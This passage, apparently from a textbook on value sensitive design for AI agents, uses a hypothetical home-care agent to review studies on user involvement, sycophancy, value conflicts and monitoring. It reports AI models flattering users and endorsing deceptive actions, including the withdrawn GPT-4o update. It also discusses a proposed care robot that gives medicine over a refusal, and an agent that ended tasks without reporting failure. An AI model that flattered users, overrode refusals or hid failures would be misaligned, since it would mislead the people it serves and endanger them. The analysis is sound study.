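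Walker and colleagues warn against applying weights from one agent or task to another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the model later predicted satisfaction much better for one system than for another, and could not distinguish between groups of users. The home-care team should therefore fit separate weights for clients, daughters and nurses, because they probably mind different things.

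### When involving the user helps

People tend to want control over an agent, but using that control takes effort. Recent experiments show that user involvement can improve the result, the experience, both or neither.

In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each of three tasks. The person and the agent shared a workspace, and either could act or send a message at any time. Users then compared the joint result with what an autonomous agent produced from the initial request alone.

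| Task | Joint result preferred | Satisfaction with the collaboration (1–5) | Share of user actions spent directly on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analysing data** | 74% | 4.06 | 21% |
| **Planning a trip** | 86% | 3.78 | 24% |
| **Writing a review of related research** | 66% | 3.06 | 32% |

Working together improved the results of all three tasks, though people may also favour something they helped to make. Users were not always satisfied with the experience, however. In data analysis, the agent did most of the coding while people thought of new questions. In the research review, users had firm views about how to organise the papers and often had to instruct the agent step by step. They got a better review but felt neutral about the experience. This suggests that people enjoy the work less when they step in more, but three tasks are too few to establish a link.

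How people and agents work together also affects user satisfaction. In a further test with professional travel planners and data analysts, Shao and colleagues compared the same agent with a version that required the person and the agent to take turns. Average satisfaction was higher without turn-taking, at 3.95 versus 3.55 for travel planning and 4.25 versus 3.55 for data analysis. In both tasks, 70% of participants preferred working without turns.

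*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied involvement more systematically. The study assigned 248 people to four groups and gave everyone six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent, which ran on the now very old GPT-3.5-turbo, first wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on the group, people could edit the plan, correct each action, do both or do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

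| Task | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchange currency (flawed plan)** | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| **Set alarms (correct plan)** | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| **Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan)** | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| **All six tasks** | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent always missed one unless somebody split the step. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it often made it worse. The trip plan was good, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could catch this only while the agent was acting. Involvement therefore helped when there was a mistake that people could fix at that stage, though even then most people didn't fix it.

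Involving people did not make their trust more accurate. In all four groups, people's trust in a plan matched its quality only about half the time. In the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of any group correctly distrusted the plan. Involvement also had no significant effect on general trust in the agent, but it raised people's workload and lowered their confidence. More than 80% of the comments about the assistant were positive, although it got only 52% of the tasks right.

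Doing less of the work can be pleasant for users without improving the result. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared a programming assistant that answers questions with an agent that does the programming. The agent cut the time people needed by 61.7% and their reported workload by 57.4%, but their code was not significantly more correct. People also moved from working with the tool to passively supervising it, which may erode their skills over time.

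These results suggest that the home-care agent should involve the client when she knows something it doesn't, such as which afternoons she likes to keep free. She probably shouldn't have to edit a dosing schedule that the nurse has already set. Asking someone to approve an action can still be worth the nuisance when the approval is meant to protect against harm.

### How approval turns into flattery

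Language models learn partly from people's approval. In a common method, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the main model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If people give slightly better ratings to answers that agree with them, training makes agreement more common, whether or not it is deserved. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the resulting tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

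Suppose the client tells the agent that she feels fine and wants to skip her evening pill. She gives five stars to a version that replies that she knows her own body best, and three to a version that suggests asking the nurse first. A company that trained its agent on these ratings would be teaching it to prefer the reply that endangers her.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. It had released the update on the basis of good results from a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's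 behaviour was slightly off.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) later found the same problem across 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair the conflict. Yet participants rated these answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

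Developers have since replaced those 11 models, so the 50% figure may be out of date. The finding about people is likely to last longer, and it means a company can't detect sycophancy by asking users whether they like the agent. In a 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues rated nine current agents against their design principles on a scale from −2 to 2, and the agents averaged −1.22 for preventing unhealthy dependency. That principle covers sycophancy along with other features, such as overclaiming, and the ratings are the judgments of three evaluators, so they don't show how often each agent flatters people.

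### Checking satisfaction against other evidence

A team can test for sycophancy by asking the agent the same question with and without the client's opinion. The client might ask whether she can skip a pill, then ask again in a separate conversation, adding that she is sure it's fine. The agent's wording can differ, and its tone can be as warm as she likes, but its advice should be the same. The team could run, for example, 200 such pairs before each release and have the nurse review any in which the advice changed.

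When the client rates the agent immediately after a conversation, she knows whether it was agreeable but often not whether it was right. A week later, she knows whether the nurse came at the agreed time, so a delayed rating is better evidence of whether the agent served her well. However, she may have forgotten the details by then, and some consequences take longer than a week to appear. The team should keep the immediate ratings too, since they better show whether the reminders annoy her.

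The client never notices some other consequences, so the team needs to check outcomes independently. Suppose a new version of the agent raises the average rating from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, but the nurse's pill counts show that missed doses have risen from 2% to 3% (invented figures). The team should not release it, and can rule out such trade-offs in advance by setting a limit on missed doses.

Finally, the team should ask people other than the user about the agent's effects, because flattery can harm someone who isn't in the conversation. If the client complains that her daughter fusses too much, an agent that always takes the client's side may please her but damage the relationship. The daughter might notice the damage before her mother does, and the nurse might notice that the client has stopped making small decisions without the agent.

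But their views shouldn't simply be averaged with the client's, because they have interests of their own. The daughter would probably give her highest rating to a version that named every visitor. If she gives a low rating to the version that keeps the names private, that may mean the agent is doing what her mother asked.

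## Deciding when values conflict

If the daughter wants to know who visits and her mother wants to keep that private, somebody has to decide between them, however carefully the team has measured their preferences. Van de Poel distinguishes such disagreements between people from conflicts between values, which can arise even when nobody disagrees. His example is a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags and anti-lock brakes.

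People can disagree about whether a value is relevant to a design, how important it is compared with other values, what it means, or what it requires in practice. The daughter might think privacy has no place within a family, or accept that it matters but put safety first. She might take privacy to mean keeping strangers out, while her mother takes it to mean deciding for herself what her daughter hears. Or they might agree on all of this and still argue about whether "your mother had company" reveals too much. The team needs to know which disagreement it faces, because a better pill box could end an argument about safety and privacy by providing more of both, but not one about whether daughters count as outsiders.

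### Four strategies for conflicting values

Two values conflict when a different design is best for each and neither value has absolute priority. If even the smallest gain in safety outweighed any loss of privacy, the team could choose the safest design. The table gives invented scores out of ten for three versions of the home-care agent.

| Design | Safety | Privacy | Total with equal weights | Total with a safety weight of 0.9 |
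|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant location sharing** | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| **Alert only after a missed dose** | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| **No sharing** | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Van de Poel describes four main strategies: optimising, satisficing, respecifying and innovating. Optimising means putting the values on a common scale and choosing the design with the highest total. With equal weights, the team would choose the alert. The alert has the highest total for any safety weight between about 0.29 and 0.83, so people can disagree substantially about the weights and still choose the same design. They would choose constant sharing only if they thought a point of safety was worth more than five points of privacy, as with a safety weight of 0.9.

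Optimising shows how much the result depends on the weights but, like any weighted score, it lets a large enough gain in one value make up for a loss in another. Cost-benefit analysis goes further and expresses every value in money. The prices are unreliable, because people typically demand far more to give up a piece of nature than they would pay to keep it. Some exchanges also seem wrong at any price, such as betraying a friend for money, which no one who understands friendship would do.

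Satisficing means setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets them all. If the minimums are 6 for safety and 5 for privacy, only the alert qualifies, however people weight the two values. This strategy needs no common scale and, like a limit on harm, rules out some trade-offs altogether. But the minimums need a justification, such as a law, a technical standard or a moral obligation. They can also give odd results, such as rejecting a design that scores 5.9 for safety and 10 for privacy.

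Respecifying means reconsidering what a value requires. When refrigerator makers had to replace ozone-destroying coolants in the 1990s, they first thought safety required a nonflammable coolant. That ruled out the coolants that did least harm to the climate. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant anyway, and a German certification institute approved the refrigerator as safe. Safety then came to mean a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, which manufacturers could achieve with propane or isobutane.

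The home-care team could similarly change "the daughter knows where her mother is" to "the daughter can find her mother in an emergency". But a team risks respecifying a value until it requires almost nothing, for example by defining privacy as keeping data within the family.

Innovating means finding a new design that eases the conflict. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the south-west. Environmentalists and fishermen objected because a dam would destroy the tidal habitat. In 1972, a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close when a flood threatened.

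For the home-care agent, a pill box that senses when the client removes a pill might improve safety without revealing anything more to the daughter. New designs can also create problems. This box would record the client's habits to the minute, and somebody would have to decide who could see that record.

### What the scores conceal

By scoring both designs in the table on "safety", the team hides a choice between two kinds of safety. Constant location sharing doesn't show whether the client has taken her pill, so its 9 must come from something else, such as finding her after a fall. The alert protects her from a different harm.

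The scores also don't show whose privacy they measure. Constant sharing might reveal which friends the client visits, and those friends had no part in the scoring. The alert deserves its 8 only if somebody answers it. The totals also treat the step from 8 to 9 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which it may not be.

If the team is sure only of how the designs rank on each value, it could just as well give the alert 5 for safety and 3 for privacy, since the alert would still rank second on both. With equal weights, the alert's total would then fall to 4, and the no-sharing design would win with 6.

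This is part of a general problem. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking and always meet a few modest conditions. The philosopher Maarten Franssen later argued that the theorem also applies to engineering design, with values in place of voters. The conditions are:

- The procedure works for any set of rankings.
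- It produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- If every value ranks one design above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two designs does not depend on whether a third is available.
- No single value always decides.

A simple points system shows how a reasonable method can fail. On each value, the best design gets two points, the next gets one and the worst gets none. All three home-care designs tie with two points in total. The team then adds a fourth design, a slightly less reliable version of constant sharing that also shows the client's location to the company's staff. Nobody would choose it, because ordinary constant sharing is better on both values. But with four designs, the points on each value run from three to zero. Ordinary constant sharing now wins with four points, while the alert and no sharing get three each, only because the team included the fourth design.

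Arrow's theorem rules out a general formula based only on rankings, but a team can still choose sensibly among three particular designs. Weighted totals avoid the problem if a point of safety is worth a fixed number of points of privacy. Satisficing avoids it by sorting designs into acceptable and unacceptable ones instead of ranking them completely.

The strategies work better together. The team can first exclude designs that break a clear moral obligation, then look for new designs that serve both values better, and only then trade one value against another. By that stage every remaining design is at least acceptable, so giving up some privacy for safety is easier to defend. If no design meets the minimums, the team may have to respecify a value or decide not to build the product.

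Sometimes neither of the two remaining designs is better, but they aren't equal either, because slightly improving one would not settle the choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". She argues that a person can reasonably commit to one and so create a reason for choosing it. In home care, the client should usually make that commitment, because she will have to live with the design.

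### When people disagree about a value

Van de Poel describes a method for handling disagreements between people called value dams and flows, which Jessica Miller and colleagues published in 2007. A value flow is a feature that most or all stakeholders want because of their values, so designers should usually include it. A value dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, even if they are few, so designers should avoid it. Miller and colleagues used the method on a system for sharing computer code within a company. They decided to show how often people used each contribution, which was a flow, but not to record who had searched for what, which was a dam.

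Critics could object that this method ignores unequal power. Van de Poel raises this worry about negotiation, where a compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginalised people or future generations. Dams and flows do somewhat better, since a few people with a strong objection can block a feature that the majority wants. But powerful people get the same veto, so the nurse's employer could block a feature that hides how long nurses spend on each visit. People who depend on someone else may also keep their objections to themselves. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) list accounting for power among eight grand challenges for value sensitive design, so researchers in the field still regard the problem as unsolved.

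Counting responses by group would help. In an invented example, a home-care company surveys 120 relatives, 60 clients and 10 nurses, and treats strong opposition from 10% of them as a dam, which rules a feature out. If all ten nurses strongly oppose timed visits and nobody else does, opposition is only about 5% overall, and the company goes ahead. If the company counts each group separately, opposition among nurses is 100%, which is above the threshold.

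Stakeholders can also negotiate or deliberate. A compromise can limit when information flows, as Harbers and Neerincx suggested for train controllers' workload data. Deliberation may lead to what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a result for different reasons. Even if the mother and daughter never agree on how much privacy matters, both might accept the missed-dose alert, the mother because it is the least intrusive way to reassure her daughter, and the daughter because it covers the risk she worries about most.

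### Conflicts that arise during use

Some conflicts appear only after the design is finished, because people keep giving an agent new instructions. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) examines whether software could use people's values to predict how they would want to settle such conflicts.

They worked with a phone app that lets families share their locations through social commitments. In a commitment, one person (the debtor) agrees with another (the creditor) to do or not do something under a certain condition. For example, Paul asks his eight-year-old daughter Mary to share her location with him when she is at the park. He also asks her not to share it from three to five o'clock, when he has a meeting. If Mary reaches the park at half past three, the app can't satisfy both requests.

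Two commitments conflict under the paper's definition if they meet five conditions:

1. They bind the same debtor.
2. One requires an action and the other forbids it.
3. The action is the same, either sharing or receiving a location.
4. The people with whom the debtor shares, or from whom she receives, overlap.
5. The conditions overlap. Two places must be the same and two periods must share some time, while a place and a period always count as overlapping.

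The last condition makes the definition cautious, so Paul's requests count as conflicting even if Mary never goes to the park in the afternoon.

The model predicts which commitment a user would keep by comparing value profiles. Each profile divides a total of 1 among friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility. The user's profile shows how important each value is to them in general, and each commitment's profile shows how far it supports each value. For each value, the model calculates which commitment's number is closer to the user's.

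Suppose the client has asked the agent to share her location with her daughter whenever she is at the park, but never on Thursday afternoons. If she goes to the park on a Thursday afternoon, the two instructions conflict. The profiles are invented.

| | Friendship | Privacy | Safety | Independence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Client in general** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
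| **Share** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Do not share** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Distance of "share" from client** | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Distance of "do not share" from client** | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Sharing is nearer on privacy and safety, not sharing is nearer on responsibility, and the other two values are tied. The distances add up to 0.40 for sharing and 0.60 for not sharing, so sharing is nearer overall. Kayal and colleagues keep the five comparisons separate instead of adding up the distances, and use a statistical model to find how much each one matters.

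The example also shows a weakness in the model, which penalises a commitment for supporting a value more than the user's profile calls for. Privacy counts in favour of sharing her location, because 0.10 is closer to the client's 0.20 than 0.40 is. Since each profile adds up to 1 and has no negative numbers, a profile can show that sharing a location supports other values more than privacy, but not that it harms privacy.

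Kayal and colleagues tested the model online with 396 adults, each of whom played either a parent or an eight-year-old child. Participants divided a pie chart to give their general profile. They then read eight short scenarios, created a request to solve the problem in each, and made another pie chart for each request. The scenarios came in pairs whose expected solutions conflicted. When a participant's two requests did conflict, they used a slider to show which one they preferred and how strongly. This produced 1,067 conflicts to analyse. In another 517 cases, participants did not create the expected pair of requests.

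People preferred the later request in 65.5% of conflicts. In 62.9%, they preferred the request from the scenario that called for sharing or receiving a location over the request from the scenario that called for a ban. The table shows how well different information predicted their choices. Every model also accounted for differences between participants.

| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
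|---|---|
| Order of the requests | 68.4% |
| Order and values, using the participant's own profile of each request | 72.3% |
| Order and values, using all participants' average profile of each request | 74.4% |
| Order and values, using both kinds of profile | 75.1% |
| Order and norm type (whether a request requires or forbids the action) | 77.6% |
| Order, norm type and values, using both kinds of profile | 77.9% |

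Values improved prediction, but recency and norm type helped more. Adding values to a model that already included both raised its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, although the improvement in fit was statistically significant. The comparison for safety helped in every model that used values, while the one for privacy never made a significant difference. Participants agreed closely about which values each request supported, so an app could use average profiles instead of asking people to draw a pie chart for every request.

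The recency effect may be partly an artefact, because the later request always appeared on the right of the slider. The preference for sharing may not carry over to home care. The scenarios concerned young children, whose parents have good reason to know where they are, and an agent that learned from these scenarios could share an adult client's location as readily as a child's.

The same participant also created both requests in each conflict, so the study covers people who contradict themselves. It does not show what the software should do when the client and her daughter give opposite instructions. Even in the simpler case, the best model was wrong more than one time in five. If the client can answer, the agent should ask her before it shares anything, since it can't undo sharing a location.

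### Privacy shared by several people

A visit involves at least two people, and they may want different people to know about it. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) presents an agent for a similar problem on social networks, where one person uploads a photo that shows several others. The uploader usually decides who sees it. ELVIRA treats everyone in the photo alike, and a conflict exists whenever their preferred audiences differ.

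The agent considers each person's preferred audience and a possible compromise, with the photo either unchanged or partly blurred. For each person *k* and option *a*, it multiplies two numbers, then adds up the results for everyone involved:

*s*(*a*) = Σ *u*ₖ(*a*) · *v*ₖ(*a*)

The utility *u* measures what the person gains or loses when particular people see the photo, and gives more weight to close contacts. The value score *v* measures how well the option fits the person's ranking of four broad values, such as making others happy and getting one's own way. It adds or subtracts four points for the top value, three for the next, and so on.

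Multiplying utility by the value score can give misleading results when both are negative. An option with a utility of −3 and a value score of −4 would get 12, while one with 2 and 3 would get 6. Unless the software corrects for this, it could recommend an option that harms a person and goes against her values.

Mosca and Such compared ELVIRA with an agent that considered only utility, an agent that considered only values, and letting the uploader decide. In simulated conflicts on real portions of Facebook's network, ELVIRA came close to the utility-only agent on utility and to the values-only agent on values. They then analysed answers from 233 people, who each judged recommendations for six photos. People found ELVIRA's recommendations somewhat more acceptable than the utility-only agent's or the uploader's choice, but not significantly more acceptable than the values-only agent's.

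ELVIRA did best on its explanations, which tell a user what would be wrong with her first choice, for example that it would not preserve everyone's privacy. The other agents gave little or no explanation, so this result mostly shows that people like being given reasons.

Adding up scores also lets one person's strong preference outweigh another's. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by considering both the group's total shortfall from its ideal outcomes and the largest single shortfall. Considering the largest shortfall follows Rawls's idea that a fair arrangement does as well as possible for whoever is worst off. In the paper's example, Frank would like to tell everyone that he is in Times Square with his uncle Harold, but Harold values his privacy. The agent tells only Frank's mother, because Frank has promised to let her know where he is.

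In simulations that drew on a survey of 58 students, Elessar improved the average and worst experiences. But the result for Frank depends partly on the weights, which are 4 for Harold's privacy and only 2 each for Frank's pleasure and social recognition. If users set their own weights, people who exaggerate will gain influence.

Judging by these systems, the client's friend should also have a say in whether the home-care agent tells the daughter the friend's name. Giving the client and the friend a veto each would probably work better than using a score, because keeping the name private does the daughter little harm and is easy to explain.

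### When the agent should turn to a person

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) considers a care robot whose user refuses medicine. Respecting the refusal protects the user's autonomy but may lead to harm. In their account, the robot can notice the refusal and look up whether the medicine is critical, but health professionals, carers and patients make the moral choice beforehand by deciding which value takes priority in each case. The robot then carries out their decision. Townsend and colleagues ask these people to choose as if they did not know whether they would be the nurse or the patient, an idea they take from Rawls.

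They express the result as rules with defeaters:

- If the medicine is critical and urgent, the robot gives it and calls for support within a minute.
- If it is critical but less urgent, the robot has two hours.
- If it is not critical, the robot accepts the refusal and counts it.
- After ten consecutive refusals of a non-critical medicine, the robot calls for support and restarts the count.

The case is hypothetical, and interviewing stakeholders is left for future work. Stakeholders would probably want changes. An adult who understands the consequences can usually refuse even vital medicine, so a robot should not give it by force. That leaves calling a person as the only defensible part of the first rule.

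The formal rule also differs from the plain-language one. The plain-language rule gives medicines of moderate or low urgency the two-hour limit, but the formal rule gives it only to those of low urgency, so moderately urgent medicines fall under the one-minute limit. A nurse who approved the plain-language rule would not know that the robot was following a stricter one.

The home-care agent's task is easier because it can only remind and report. Under its repaired rule, it already alerts the nurse about a critical medicine even if the client objects, so the team only needs to add a rule for repeated refusals of a minor one. The agent should also ask a person when two instructions conflict and no rule covers the case, at least if a wrong guess could do lasting harm. While it waits, it should choose the option people can still reverse, which usually means withholding a name but not an alert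 about a heart pill.

The agent also has to choose the right person to ask. The nurse can judge how long a heart pill can wait, but she has no authority to decide whether the daughter hears about the client's friend. That decision belongs to the client and her friend, so the agent should not ask the daughter, even if she would answer fastest.

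## Testing the whole system and watching it in use

Once the team has settled the conflicts it can foresee, it has to test the whole system, including the people who answer the alerts. Staged missed doses and questions about visitors show whether the system meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements capture what safety and privacy mean to the client, or whether she is safer after a year with the agent.

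San Francisco's school district used an algorithm to assign children to schools. The algorithm was meant to promote equity, among other values, but the district voted to replace it because it wasn't doing so in practice. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) examines the algorithm using value sensitive design, which researchers can apply to finished systems as well as new ones. The algorithm failed partly because its designers made wrong assumptions about families' priorities and constraints, which testing the software against its specification would not have revealed.

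Van de Poel suggests testing a prototype first as its designers intended it to be used, then in ways they did not expect, and looking for unintended consequences. But he writes that there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embeds its intended values. A team can still look for cases where an indicator does not reflect the value it is meant to measure.

### When an indicator passes and the value fails

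Suppose the company tries the home-care agent in 30 homes for 30 days, with two doses a day. The nurses count the leftover pills and follow up on each alert. All the results in this example are invented.

| | Client confirmed | Client did not confirm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dose taken** | 1,680 | 40 | 1,720 |
| **Dose not taken** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **Total** | 1,740 | 60 | 1,800 |

The safety indicator is the share of unconfirmed doses for which somebody acknowledges an alert in time. If the daughters and nurses acknowledged all 60 alerts in time, the indicator is 100% and the agent passes. But clients had confirmed 60 of the 80 doses they never took, so three-quarters of the missed doses raised no alert.

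The pill counts revealed the problem because they go wrong for different reasons than the confirmations do. If the team had instead added a spoken confirmation to the button, both measures would have depended on what the client reported, and would probably have been wrong together. Pill counts can also miss mistakes, because a client who skips one dose and doubles another leaves the right number in the box. A camera over the pill box would catch both mistakes, but it would intrude on the client's privacy. The team could use a more intrusive measure for a short time in a few homes where the clients agree, to learn how far to trust the ordinary one.

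The people affected by a system can also judge whether it serves their values, and may notice a failure that a metric doesn't show. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of designers who simplify an interface to make it more accessible, but exclude users who depended on the removed information. The average usability score could rise even though those users were excluded.

People can judge only what they can observe. The client knows whether she feels watched, but not whether the agent has hinted to her daughter about who visited on Thursday. The daughter knows what the agent told her, and the friend knows whether she has been visiting less often. The team should ask each of them about the part they can see.

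The team can test an indicator more directly by changing the conditions. In homes where the pills are only vitamins, it could play each reminder once instead of repeating it. If confirmations fell but the pill counts stayed the same, the confirmations had partly reflected clients' wish to stop the noise. Herrmann and colleagues similarly recommend methods that separate the causes of an outcome from things that only accompany it.

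Even a perfect indicator wouldn't show that the agent had helped. In the table, clients missed 4.4% of doses, but they might have missed 4% without the agent. To find out, the company could choose half the homes at random to receive the agent three months later than the others, and compare the two groups in the meantime.

That comparison should include everything else that changes when people start using the agent. Van de Poel describes how energy-saving products are cheaper to run, so people use them more and cancel out the saving. Similarly, a care company might see good reminder data and cut the nurse's visits from two a week to one (invented figures). The agent would still pass every test, but the client could be less safe than before.

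### What users of one agent reported

Large studies of agents in everyday use are still rare. Ma and colleagues carried out one on OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp.

The researchers collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned the agent, from 31 January to 26 April 2026. Automated screening kept 187,479 that seemed to describe the writer's own experience. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to identify in each one a value at stake, the aspect of the agent it concerned, whether the agent had supported the value, and any outcome for the user. They analyzed the 73,093 posts to which the model assigned one of 21 values and one of 18 aspects. Twelve of the values came from Friedman and colleagues' list of thirteen, and the researchers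 added nine, such as affordability and dependability.

Autonomy (19.9% of posts) and dependability (19.8%) were the most common values. Writers described the value as supported in 54.6% of posts (the met rate). The researchers sorted the values into six groups. The last column of the table gives an aspect that stood out in each group and how many times larger its share was in that group than among all posts.

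| Value group | What it covers | Met rate | Aspect that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous operation** | The user's goals and peace of mind while the agent works | 77.3% | Changes the agent makes (2.3) |
| **Reviewability** | Seeing, approving and answering for its actions | 53.9% | Human oversight (9.2) |
| **Affordable operation** | The money and resources it consumes | 47.9% | Resource accounting (4.2) |
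| **Dependable operation** | Whether it keeps working, and how easy it is to repair | 46.9% | Error handling (3.7) |
| **Bounded reach** | What it may access, and who controls that | 44.4% | Access to files and accounts (5.7) |
| **Equitable access** | Who can use it at all | 42.8% | Installation and login (3.9) |

Met rates varied even more between aspects, from 81.3% for planning to 35.3% for resource accounting, which covers what the agent uses and what the user pays. The underlying language model was the most discussed aspect but did not stand out much in any group. Ma and colleagues conclude that values clustered around the conditions users set for the agent's work, especially its cost, its reach and when it had to ask, more than around its output.

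Among the 44,767 posts that reported an outcome, the met rate was 67.7% in posts about how well the agent did the task and 76.1% in posts about time. It was lower in posts that described a burden on the writer's money or other resources (34.7%), the work of supervising the agent (29.4%), or exposure to risk (10.7%).

Some of these contrasts follow from the categories. The researchers defined risk exposure as harm that a writer reported or clearly expected, so few such posts could describe a value as supported. Most of those writers were worried about access they had granted rather than harm they had suffered. Similarly, posts about affordability naturally mention bills, and that group contained 96.1% of all posts about resource accounting. The result for supervision is more informative because the met rate was below half in all six value groups.

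The posts also show what went wrong. One user discovered that they were being charged for the agent to check its schedule 48 times a day. Another had to approve each step by hand because the agent was running on a computer without a screen and its requests never appeared. Users of free models complained that a task could end with the work not done and no error message.

Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. A gate is a limit the user sets once, a record lets the user check the work afterwards, and a request interrupts the work for an answer. Users rarely minded gates and records, but they objected to requests about steps they had already approved and to requests that appeared where they couldn't answer.

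The researchers therefore recommend a spending ceiling that the agent cannot exceed, narrow access by default, and approvals that last within the scope the user chose. They also suggest letting users write their own test of whether a task is complete. The nurse using the home-care agent could specify that a visit counts as booked only when it appears in her calendar.

They also suggest recording the settings an agent ran under next to its score. Otherwise, a home-care company that reported one leakage rate for all homes could hide a problem. If most clients had switched off updates to their daughters, the rate would be low mainly because the agent sent so few updates.

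The percentages are shares of posts, not of users or tasks, so 77.3% doesn't mean OpenClaw respected people's autonomy 77.3% of the time. One person may have written dozens of posts, and people tend to write about unusually good or bad experiences. The writers were also early adopters, and many ran the agent on hardware they had set up themselves.

The machine coding adds more uncertainty. Six people checked the model's labels on 400 posts and found them at least 90% accurate for each kind of label. But the researchers had used the same 400 posts to develop the categories, and the checkers could see the model's answers before giving their own. On a score that counts rare categories as heavily as common ones, agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.92 out of 1, so the figures for rare categories are less reliable. When the researchers tested the screening on 50 posts, about a tenth of the posts it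 kept did not belong, and it missed about a fifth of the posts that belonged.

The screening also removed second-hand accounts. This makes sense for a study of users, but it leaves out indirect stakeholders, such as someone whose private email a friend's agent has read.

### When values change

Monitoring can also show that the team is measuring something people no longer care about or now understand differently. Van de Poel distinguishes five kinds of value change. The home-care examples and the responses in the table are invented.

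| What changes | In the home-care agent | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| **A new value emerges or becomes more prominent in society** | Families start asking how much electricity the agent uses | Hold a new round of elicitation, because nobody listed sustainability |
| **An existing value becomes relevant to the technology** | The nurse's employer starts ranking nurses by their visit times, which raises questions of fairness | Ask the nurses, then write a new requirement |
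| **Values change in relative importance** | After a fall, the client cares more about safety and less about privacy | Ask her again, then revise the requirements that traded one for the other |
| **People understand a value differently** | Privacy comes to include not having a microphone in the bedroom | Write a new requirement and choose a new measure |
| **A value requires something different in practice** | A new pill box can sense when the client removes a pill | Replace the old measure and recheck its threshold |

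The fourth kind happened with Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera. People felt that it invaded their privacy even when the wearer wasn't recording, so designers had to consider privacy of space as well as of information. Van de Poel's example of the fifth kind is ships, where a safe plastic hull has to meet quite different requirements from a safe steel one.

A problem like the one with Google Glass could arise in the client's home. Suppose that after five months the nurse finds a tea towel over the bedroom speaker. The agent has never revealed a visitor's name, so the privacy indicator still shows no failures. When the nurse asks, the client says she doesn't like something listening while she gets dressed. The towel also muffles her evening reminder, which puts her safety at risk too.

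The team needs a new norm that nothing should listen in a room where the client doesn't want it to. A lower threshold for leaks would not help, because no information has leaked. To meet the norm, the team could require a switch that physically disconnects the microphone but lets reminders play. To measure whether the requirement is met, a technician could check in 50 homes that the switch works and that clients can tell which position turns the microphone off. The team should also ask other clients before changing every device, because some may rely on the microphone to call for help from bed.

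The client may have felt this way from the start. In that case, her values did not change and the team failed to ask about them. The remedy is the same, but the team should then also look for gaps in its original interviews.

None of the indicators would have led the team to the towel. Somebody had to visit, notice something odd and know whom to tell. The company could ask nurses to report such workarounds, and it could interview a few clients, relatives and friends every six months. It should also interview them after events that often change people's priorities, such as a fall, a new diagnosis or news of a serious leak.

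Living with a technology can change people's values. *Evaluating value mediation in patients with chronic low-back pain using virtual reality* treats this as something researchers can study in patients. So a team shouldn't always relax a requirement when people stop objecting. If the client no longer objects to her daughter hearing about every visit, she may mind less, or she may have given up arguing. An interviewer should ask her which it is, preferably when her daughter isn't there.

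### Whether value sensitive design produces better systems

All this takes time and money, so a company could reasonably ask whether VSD leads to better systems than ordinary good design. Research so far hasn't shown whether it does.

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) reviewed 219 papers from 1996 to 2016. It found that 106 used none of value sensitive design's three investigations, 63 only analysed what various values mean, 22 contributed particular techniques and 11 proposed extensions. Just 17 developed a technology using all three investigations.

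Even these 17 projects often left out parts of the method. Only four reported moving back and forth between the investigations, as the web-cookie project did when its trials led to a new criterion for consent. Three described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but only one used a structured method to deal with such conflicts.

Most of the empirical work consisted of asking people what they thought. Ten of the 17 projects used interviews, surveys or both. Two used value scenarios, and one each used prototypes, focus groups, co-design workshops and content analysis. Only one used field experiments, to study GPS tracking in dementia care.

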